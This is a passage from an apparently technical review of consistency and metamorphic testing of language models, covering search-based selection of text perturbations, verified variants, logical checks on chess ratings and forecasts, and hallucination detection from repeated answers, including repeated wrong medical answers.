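The 191 published relations can be combined without limit, so a tester has to choose among them. A program can search for the most productive set. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) starts with 240 relations and allows up to four text changes to be stacked on the same input. It searches with genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates from each round, combine them, alter a few at random and repeat. It counts a set as good if the set causes many violations in Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 70B while using little computing.

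Pursuing that goal alone would favour changes that make the text unreadable. After enough deletions, the product comment "Nothing - All good for purpose" becomes "Nohin! - All od fr purpe", and almost any model's answer will change. The researchers therefore multiplied each relation's violation rate by the similarity between the original text and the variant. In their example, a relation with a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a more destructive one with a violation rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

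All four algorithms beat random selection. The best one was also the slowest, taking 12 to 18 hours for a single search on the sentiment task, compared with 3.5 to 6.5 hours for the others. Across both models and both tasks (sentiment and summarising), three changes, which Hyun and colleagues call "silver bullets", appeared repeatedly in the best sets: using leetspeak spellings such as "m33t" for "meet", adding random words, and replacing words with synonyms.

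The larger experiment gives mixed evidence on that point. Cho and colleagues also single out inserting words as a reliable way to find real faults. But the "m33t" style produced violations in only 11% of their tests, well below average, even though both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B. Differences in the tasks and the methods of comparing answers may be enough to explain the discrepancy. A relation that works well in one setting still needs to be tested in another.

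There are two further reasons for caution. First, similar wording is only a rough indicator of the same meaning. "Tired" and "tried" differ only in the order of two letters, and the small change from "can breathe" to "can't breathe" would matter greatly to a doctor. Second, the search scored each set by the average success of its relations and gave no credit for variety, so three relations that all exposed the same weakness would score as well as three that exposed different ones. In conventional programs, sets of dissimilar relations generally caught more faults, so the highest-scoring set may not be the most informative.

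### Checking the variants before using them

A tester can also take more care over each variant instead of choosing among relations. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) targeted the words a model relied on most. They found these by masking words one at a time and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A second language model then rewrote the text by removing or softening an influential word, or by adding a misleading one.

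Every variant then had to pass two automatic checks. The first used a model trained on inference to estimate whether the original text x implied the variant x′ and whether the variant implied the original. The score was the lower of the two probabilities:

M(x, x′) = min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x)).

Taking the lower value matters because a variant that only leaves something out still follows from the original. "I have a headache" follows from "I have a headache and a stiff neck", but not the other way round, and the missing symptom could change the advice. The second check used a language model to measure how much less natural the variant was than the original.

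When Chen and Besenk deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its prediction on 17.57% of the variants, but only 1.71% remained as verified failures after the checks. They conclude that unchecked tests greatly exaggerate how fragile models are. Their combined method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of changing the text. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the careful rewriting, since with the same kind of rewriting, targeting influential words instead of random ones raised the rate of verified failures only from 3.91% to 4.63%.

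They also asked people recruited online to judge a sample of variants. Of those that the first check had accepted, 94.7% kept their original label, but so did 82% of all the variants in this comparison. The check also rejected more than a quarter of the variants that kept their label, so the fall from 17.57% to 1.71% comes partly from discarding valid tests.

For medical questions, the check on natural wording is the more worrying of the two. People judged that 74% of the plain deletions kept their label, but that only 44% were fluent. Clumsy text is a poor test if nobody would write it, but patients do write messages like "headache 3 days, dr or not?", which might well fail a fluency check. A tester who filtered out such messages would lose some of the variants that most need testing.

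The first check is also lenient. It accepted variants that scored above 0.08, a threshold the researchers chose after looking at how many failures survived at different levels. One of their examples of a change that supposedly preserves meaning scored 0.65. It turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model would be right to lower its rating of the film after that change.

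The experiment used small models trained for a single classification task, and it needed labels because it began only with items the models had classified correctly. Reading several violations can also show a tester which shortcut a model is taking, which the violation rate alone does not. One model changed the category of a story about European shares when "AFP", the name of a news agency, was removed from the headline. Other models stopped recognising a report of a software bug when the word "bug" was removed, though the text still described the error. The tester can then look for the same shortcut elsewhere.

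Language models can also propose new relations, and 34 of the 93 studies in Zheng and colleagues' survey use them to automate some part of metamorphic testing. The survey reports that the models have found valid relations that human testers had overlooked, along with many that sound plausible but are wrong. Zheng and colleagues suspect that effort is shifting from inventing relations to checking them. They suggest that experts review the proposed relations and that models from different families criticise one another's proposals. They also note that the field has no common standard for reporting false alarms, which makes it hard to tell whether any of these refinements improves on the last.

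### Deciding what a person should check next

False alarms do less harm when the tester is tracking changes in the violation rate. Terragni suggests that teams start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and run them whenever the model or its instructions change. If the same variants give a violation rate of 12% one month and 20% the next, something has changed, even if a third of the alarms are false both times. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or may have begun to make the same mistakes more consistently.

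Cho and colleagues propose a second use for the violations, which is to choose what people label next. The program searches a large body of unlabelled text for inputs on which the model breaks a relation. Experts then write the correct answers for those inputs alone, and the team tests the model against those answers.

How much this saves depends on whether the expert checks only the source answer or looks at the variant as well. On the figures above, a team that labelled 100 source questions in question answering would find about 25 wrong source answers if every question had a violation and about 24 if none did, a difference that hardly justifies selecting by violation. An expert who also looks at the variant can learn more from each pair. If the change preserved the meaning, the expert can use one label to mark both answers and will find at least one mistake. If the change damaged the question,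 the expert can discard the pair and perhaps repair the relation that produced it. But an expert who sees only violations will miss the 27% of tests in which the model was wrong and the relation held.

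## Logical checks where nobody knows the right answer

Cho and colleagues could count the errors their tests missed because every text in their experiment had a label. Some questions have no such labels. Nobody can say exactly how good a complicated chess position is, nobody knows yet what the 100-metre world record will be in 2036, and judges disagree about who should get bail. Fluri and colleagues ran their consistency checks on these three subjects. They wanted a way to find mistakes in a model that is better at its task than the people checking it, as chess programs already are.

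### One chess position, two ratings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player will win). A person usually can't check a rating, but even a beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. If White and Black swap positions, each takes over the other's chances. Turning the board around makes no difference either if nobody can castle and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change either player's chances. And because a rating assumes best play, it should hardly change when the player makes the move the program recommends.

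Master games rarely reach positions without pawns, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions to test rotations and reflections. They tested the other three relations on 400,000 positions from a database of games.

| Relation | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
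| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. Differences were also more likely to appear in the first row because it lists the largest gap among several versions of each board. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

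Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for the positions with the largest disagreements. It found up to nine times as many of the most serious failures, with differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% under random sampling, but it found fewer small differences. A guided search is good for showing that a dangerous failure exists, but its violation rate does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter one.

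These violations prove that a rating is wrong, but not that the program contains a bug. An earlier team had found similar inconsistencies in Stockfish, another leading chess program. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the tests in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched further ahead. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain search depth. They concluded that the method was not yet effective for finding faults in Stockfish. The original ratings were still inaccurate, but apparently because the program had stopped calculating too early. Leela also improved with more calculation, though eight times as much reduced its failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

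General-purpose language models do far worse. In a chess paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 500 positions before and after a half-turn of the board. Each model gave ratings within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. Averaging only over pairs with two ordinary ratings would have excluded these refusals, leaving just 32 of the 500 pairs for one model. A tester of medical advice who discarded every refusal could get a similarly misleading average.

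### Forecasts and bail decisions

For the forecasts, Fluri and colleagues wrote 1,220 variants of 380 questions and put them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023. Fifty of the questions were about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who have climbed Everest. The models forecast each quantity in each of five years between 2025 and 2040. The researchers used a rank correlation, ρ, to measure how well the order of the forecasts matched the only possible order. They scored violations as (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 if the order is right and 1 if it is exactly reversed, and called any violation above 0.2 "strong".

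| Relation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both sides of Bayes' rule give the probability that A and B both happen, so they must be equal. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every relation except Bayes' rule, which is also the most complicated.

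The researchers asked each question several times and used the median answer. When they repeated identical questions as a control, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They also instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong violations of the first relation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those for paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A company that trains its model to pass one consistency check cannot assume that the model will do better on the others.

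Newer models mostly get the simplest logical relations right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on forecasting markets and found that most of them correctly handled outcomes that exclude or contain one another.

The bail experiment used the criminal records of 1,560 real defendants. Fluri and colleagues created ten altered versions of each record, all clearly better or worse than the original, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether the defendant should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. This low rate does not show that the model's decisions were legally sound, because a model can apply a bad rule consistently. Fluri and colleagues suspect the rate was low because each record had only a few entries, to which the model could apply a simple rule.

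They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact of the case changed the verdict only when the model was nearly undecided. Paraphrasing the fact that the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" verdicts. This is a second example of a targeted search finding a weakness that random changes mostly missed.

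### Advice about what something is worth

Some requests for advice have no right answer. Whether cleaner rivers are worth a $200 tax, for example, depends on what a household values. Economists have surveyed people about such choices for decades. They can't compare the replies with a true value, so they check whether the replies change sensibly with price, quantity and income.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality and asked each to advise a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up. They tested nine versions of the clean-up, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and three household incomes, repeating each combination ten times with each model, for a total of 16,200 recommendations. They made the models advisers because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake,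 whereas people who would pay less for it may simply find the question difficult.

The simplest check is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. With a $3,000 tax, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did so 0% and 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed less obviously. In five of eight comparisons, they valued cleaning up a whole region less than cleaning up the local area inside it.

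Alexander and Kling also asked Haiku for the highest tax that a household on $100,000 should accept. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that a poorer household accept $3,000. Haiku may have tended to vote yes regardless of the question, and the researchers had not yet tried reversing the order of the two options.

The newest models passed every test of price, quantity and income that could be scored. But their values for the clean-up were about four and six times those of the people in the original survey, and the tests do not show whose values were better. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

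### Which violations prove an error

Fluri and colleagues chose soundness (every reported error is real) over completeness by using mainly relations that always hold. Completeness would also require catching a chess rating that is equally wrong before and after a rotation of the board. Their choice makes sense because no human can check the chess rating to settle a doubtful case later, so the relation has to be beyond doubt from the start. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, could read a reported violation and dismiss it as a false alarm.

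The relations in these experiments are not all equally strict, and neither are the ones a tester might use for medical advice:

| Why the relation holds | Example | Medical equivalent | What a violation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, probability or the rules of a game | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Meningitis can't be more likely than "a serious cause" | At least one answer is wrong |
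| A widely accepted principle | A worse criminal record should not earn bail | A fever and a stiff neck should not make the advice less urgent | At least one answer is wrong, if the principle fits the case |
| Two texts mean the same | A paraphrased question gets the same forecast | A reworded message gets the same advice | Probably an error, but somebody should compare the texts |
| A usual pattern | People pay less for clean water far from home | A new headache is usually more worrying at 70 than at 20 | Nothing by itself, though it may be worth a closer look |

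Even a strict relation may need tolerance. Leela's rating can legitimately shift a little after a recommended move is played, because the end of the game is one move closer, so Fluri and colleagues ignored very small differences. A record time can get slower if officials annul the current record, though a forecaster would rarely have reason to predict that.

A relation can also become inexact when a program creates the variants. In 223 of the 500 pairs that Hu and colleagues rotated, the rotation removed castling rights, so the two positions were not exactly equivalent. The researchers had to rely on Stockfish to confirm that the difference was small.

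### Are more consistent models more accurate?

Forecasts can be tested for both consistency and accuracy, because their outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and the researchers already knew the outcomes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They measured consistency with ten relations.

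To put all ten on one scale, they calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.06. Each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%, but the second pair scores worse because ten points matter more near certainty.

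Some relations were much better guides to accuracy than others. The best was the rule for conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Violations of it correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate.

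A possible reason is that some relations are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. By their definitions, it would pass seven of the ten. On the news questions, the three checks it would fail were also the three that correlated best with accuracy, at 0.63 to 0.75. The pattern was weaker on the website questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20. A tester should therefore prefer relations that a model can't satisfy by always giving the same answer.

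When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They became more consistent on the targeted relations, but not reliably on others. Training for accuracy may, however, improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events also reduced its contradictions, although the training did not target them.

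The link between consistency and accuracy also appears among newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen of them about the next day's share returns. Each model gave probabilities for fourteen overlapping ranges, each in a separate conversation. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% for the two combined. A trader could have guaranteed a profit of 0.011 by splitting one unit of stakes equally among three bets. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave largely the same order as ranking them by profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

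Andrews and Sarkar also show that a tester can easily create or hide contradictions. In tests on the most consistent model, adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less consistent. Asking for all fourteen probabilities in one message removed nearly all the contradictions. Different patients ask their questions in separate conversations, so a test that puts related questions together could make a chatbot look more consistent than it is in use.

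In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models translate English paragraphs into another language and back three times, then measured how much of the meaning remained. To validate the method, they compared six models' scores with standard automatic ratings from a 2024 translation competition and found correlations above 0.8 for both language pairs tested, Czech–Ukrainian and English–Chinese.

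In the Czech–Ukrainian comparison, one very weak model scored 44.9 while the other five scored between 95.9 and 98.1, which almost guarantees a high correlation. Without the weak model, the correlation would be about 0.87 with one of the standard ratings and 0.68 with the other, which is still respectable for five models. But a high round-trip score can't prove that a translation is good, because a model that returned the English text untranslated would get a perfect score.

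Weak models can also be consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with consistency across paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch on clinical questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every data set but answered only 33% to 43.5% of questions correctly. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but answered 49% to 65% correctly.

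The most direct challenge to consistency as a sign of quality comes from medicine. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) used twelve tests covering 491 concepts to check whether ten models' judgments were consistent with what they had written. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to solve it. The more consistent models repeated known medical mistakes more often, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Perfect consistency was associated with about three times the odds of repeating a mistake, compared with chance-level consistency.

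That result rests on differences between ten models; within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The link also weakened substantially without one test, which measured whether a model would write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Doing so is close to a medical mistake in itself, since a common failure in the collection was to give roughly the right advice but leave out the warning signs. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that they could not fully separate consistency from a model's tendency to say yes.

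The choice of mistakes may have mattered too. They came from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), which collected errors from simulated consultations. In one consultation, a model proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause bleeding. Medical experts confirmed 211 distinct mistakes. But the collection included only scenarios in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeated the mistake, and both models were among the ten that Mancoridis and Hitzig compared.

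A ranking of models also doesn't show which of a model's answers to trust. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) studied this question by testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers. They made ten kinds of changes to each question and compared 23,170 sets of answers. When a model's answers varied, its original answer was wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% when they were consistent. This difference is much clearer than the one Cho and colleagues found, perhaps because a second model had checked the variants and most of the questions were multiple choice. But about 90% of the sets were consistent, so they accounted for 60% of all the wrong answers despite their low error rate.

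## Repeated answers and errors that every answer shares

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question again. The tester doesn't have to write variants, so there is no risk of a paraphrase accidentally changing the meaning. But as with variants, matching answers may all be wrong.

### From repeated answers to a suspicion score

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repetition to find invented facts, often called hallucinations. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then write twenty more versions of each with more randomness in its choice of words. A language model judged whether each of the twenty versions supported each sentence of the original passage. Each "no" counted as 1 and each "yes" as 0, and the average was the sentence's score. For example, a sentence giving a date of birth that none of the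 twenty versions supports scores 1.

Human markers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Flagging the highest-scoring sentences raised this to 93%, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. On a harder test, which counted only major errors and left out passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, the figure rose from 30% to 53%. Comparing the sentences with the real Wikipedia article instead raised it to 65%, so the model's other answers were a useful but incomplete substitute for outside evidence.

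Short answers pose a different problem, because a model can give the same answer in many different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

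−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (Their main version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the simple shares work about as well.) If all ten replies to the headache question recommend a doctor, the entropy is 0. If seven recommend a doctor, two recommend waiting and one recommends going to hospital, it is 0.80. Ten different answers would give 2.30.

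In one example, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Entropy can expose arbitrary errors of this kind. The researchers measured how well it did so with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The average over 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

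The grouping still caused some false alarms. A model asked when a television service was launched sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different answers. Farquhar described the more serious limitation in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### Questioning the answer

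A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may still contradict it when asked about the answer itself. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaQA, a method based on this idea. The model answers a question in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan." It then writes several sentences that mean the same and several that mean the opposite, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball." MetaQA prompts the model separately to judge whether each sentence is true. The model should accept every restatement and reject every negation. Each failure counts as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5, and MetaQA flags the original answer if the average is at least 0.5.

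In one example, ChatGPT gave much the same wrong answer to a legal question nearly every time. SelfCheckGPT scored the answer only 0.1, while MetaQA scored it 1.0 because ChatGPT did not confirm the claim in any form.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 1,582 questions. With GPT-4o, averaged over three question sets, MetaQA flagged 50% of the wrong answers and SelfCheckGPT flagged 31%. About 70% of the answers that MetaQA flagged were wrong, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. The comparison may favor MetaQA, because SelfCheckGPT depends on the model varying its answers, and Yang and colleagues report using a setting with very little randomness in all their experiments. MetaQA still missed half the errors, because a model can also be consistent about a false claim.

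(Before the test, the researchers also had to update the answer key for 238 of the 817 questions in one set, because it was out of date or left out correct answers.)

In *MetaRAG*, Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025) adapted the method for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Their program splits a reply into single factual claims, writes restatements and negations of each, and asks a language model to check them against the documents. The whole reply gets the score of its worst claim, so harmless claims can't offset a dangerous one. They illustrate this with an imagined reply that ibuprofen is "safe throughout pregnancy", when the document warns against it in the last three months.

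This check can catch an error that the model always makes if the document contradicts it. The document serves as the test oracle, so the method is only as reliable as what the chatbot retrieves. The evidence is also thin. Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 67 replies about one company's internal documents, and 31 of the replies contained unsupported claims. They tried 26 configurations and reran four of the best, which had average F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.94. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. Because they chose the configurations using the same 67 replies, the scores are probably higher than they would be on new replies.

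### How much answers vary on their own

A tester who compares two wordings also needs to repeat each one, to find out how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Total scores can hide this variation. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 335 questions five times in late 2023. GPT-4's score stayed between 269 and 274, but it gave the same answer all five times to only 265 questions (79%). Between the third and fourth attempts, its score fell by only five, although 18 answers went from right to wrong, 13 went from wrong to right, and six changed from one wrong option to another.

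On the fourth attempt, 11% of the answers changed even though the questions were worded the same. If the researchers had reworded every question before that attempt, they could easily have blamed the new wording for those changes.

A little algebra shows how to separate the two effects. Let a and b be the shares of replies that recommend a doctor under two wordings of the headache question. Two replies to the same wording differ with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), depending on the wording. Replies to different wordings differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The disagreement between wordings therefore exceeds the average disagreement within them by

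(a − b)².

If the model recommends seeing a doctor in 80% of replies to one wording and 60% of replies to another, two replies to different wordings disagree 44% of the time. Two replies to the same wording already disagree 40% of the time on average. The rewording therefore adds only four points to the disagreement rate, although it lowers the share of patients told to see a doctor by 20 points.

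Comparing the two shares directly is therefore better, but it takes many replies. If the wording had no effect and the true share were 70%, twenty replies to each wording would show a gap of 20 points or more more than one time in five. With eighty replies to each, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred. A tester with many questions can ask each one fewer times and look for an average effect, but will then learn little about any single question.

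Models can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned it off and tested four newer models on 1,080 questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Each model gave the same answer in all five sessions on about 93% to 95% of questions with one correct option. This fell to between 72% and 84% on multiple-choice questions, a separate and harder category. The most consistent models were not always the most accurate. On these harder questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 82% of the time but fully consistent on only 72% of questions, while Grok 4.1 Fast was right 72% of the time and consistent on 81%.

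The US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance on medical software that uses AI, distinguishes repeatability (agreement under the same conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under different, specified conditions). In this report's terms, run-to-run variation limits repeatability, and disagreement between variants limits reproducibility. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) turned these definitions into measurements in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models. They gave three models 518 exam cases and 90 real cases from a programme for undiagnosed diseases. They presented each case with five alternative instructions on how to reason, such as working through the underlying biology or updating probabilities. They ran each combination 100 times and collected 912,000 responses.

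They compared the meanings of the responses using vectors, as Cho and colleagues had. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next words. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was the most reproducible in meaning. For GPT-4, the researchers could compare repeatability with accuracy, using diagnoses that doctors had marked in an earlier study. Under four of the five instructions, its responses were no more repeatable on cases it had diagnosed correctly than on cases it had got wrong. Under the fifth, which told it to reason intuitively from symptoms, the spread of next-word probabilities was linked to accuracy.

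This seems to conflict with the results for semantic entropy, where varying answers were a fairly good sign of error. The difference may be due to measurement, since Farquhar and colleagues grouped short answers by what they claimed, whereas Shyr and colleagues compared whole responses. Two long discussions of the same patient can be very similar and still end in different diagnoses. Testers of medical advice should therefore compare the actions recommended in each reply.

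### Eight identical wrong answers

Exam results can prove that a model repeats some of its errors, even when the individual answers are unpublished. In an average session, Grok 4.1 Fast was wrong on 28% of the harder thalassaemia questions, but its answers varied across the five sessions on only 19% of them. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 9% of the questions. In the radiation exam, Llama 2 gave the same answer every time to 273 questions, more than GPT-4 did. By the same reasoning, at least 98 of those answers were wrong.

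Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted such errors directly. They studied a system that asks a language model each medical exam question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its eight answers often agreed at once, and the agreement was often wrong:

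| Question set | Questions with eight identical answers in the first round | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, this meant that 100 of the 746 answers were wrong, and a tester could not use the votes to tell them from the 646 right ones. Without an answer key, the tester would also have trouble telling whether a new set of questions resembles the top row of the table or the bottom one.

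One part of ProbeGuard, a method from Wang and colleagues, compares the reasons a model gives for identical answers. They argue that if the model knows the answer, its eight explanations should rest on the same medical mechanism, whereas a model that has absorbed an error will make up a new justification each time. ProbeGuard takes the concluding sentences from each explanation and uses a small language model to estimate how far each conclusion implies the others. The score is the average over all 28 pairs.

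This helped only a little. Among the unanimous MedQA answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The concluding sentences may contain too little of the reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' example, the extracted sentence says only that option C is the most accurate description. A model can also learn a false explanation along with a false answer and repeat both.

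The other part of ProbeGuard presents the model with counter-evidence. The model writes two to four search queries designed to challenge its own answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers the question eight more times with those documents, instructed to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The answer counts as flipped if most of the new replies no longer support it. On MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

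The contents of the documents caused most of the flips. On MedQA, challenging the model without documents flipped none of the 746 answers, and unrelated documents flipped 1.0% of the wrong ones. The relevant documents with a neutral instruction flipped 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones, almost as many as the full method. This matters because language models often change their answers when merely questioned, and a test that measured only this tendency would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

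A flip is still weak evidence that any one answer is wrong, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped (14.0%), compared with about 27 of the right answers (4.2%). Roughly two out of three flips therefore moved the model away from a right answer, and the other 86 wrong answers did not change. A doctor can use flips to decide which answers to check first, but the system should not simply adopt the new answer.

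Counting the individual replies that changed gave a finer score, with an AUROC of 0.642 on the unanimous MedQA answers. Combining this score with the comparison of reasons gave 0.685. Over all MedQA questions, including those on which the first answers differed, ProbeGuard reached 0.696. Agreement in the first round, which takes no extra computation to measure, scored 0.677. Agreement in the final round scored only 0.512, but it is a weak baseline because the system keeps going until the answers agree.

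ProbeGuard also decides when the system should decline to answer. It needs questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among the answered questions below a set limit, with 95% confidence. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, but answering all of them would also have met the limit, with 13.4% errors. With a limit of 10%, the method could not approve any answers until the researchers added more questions with known answers, and then it approved 22%.

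All three models in the experiment were small, with about eight billion parameters each, but their results varied a good deal. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which its developers trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers much more readily, flipping up to 28.3% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. The largest current models probably make fewer unanimous errors on these exams, but the experiment didn't measure how many they make or how they respond to counter-evidence. It also used only multiple-choice questions, so it didn't test either remedy on advice in ordinary prose.

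### Does a second model help?

If a model repeats its mistakes, a tester might ask a second model. Methods that followed *SelfCheckGPT* soon added this step, and *SAC3* (2023) compared a model's answers with its answers to reworded questions and with a second model's answers. The second model helps less when the two models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors in two large public collections of exam answers. In a collection covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and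 had different designs. Earlier, Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found enough of a pattern in models' wrong answers to sort the models into families.

The high agreement doesn't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods, because models can agree more often than random choice would predict for other reasons. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

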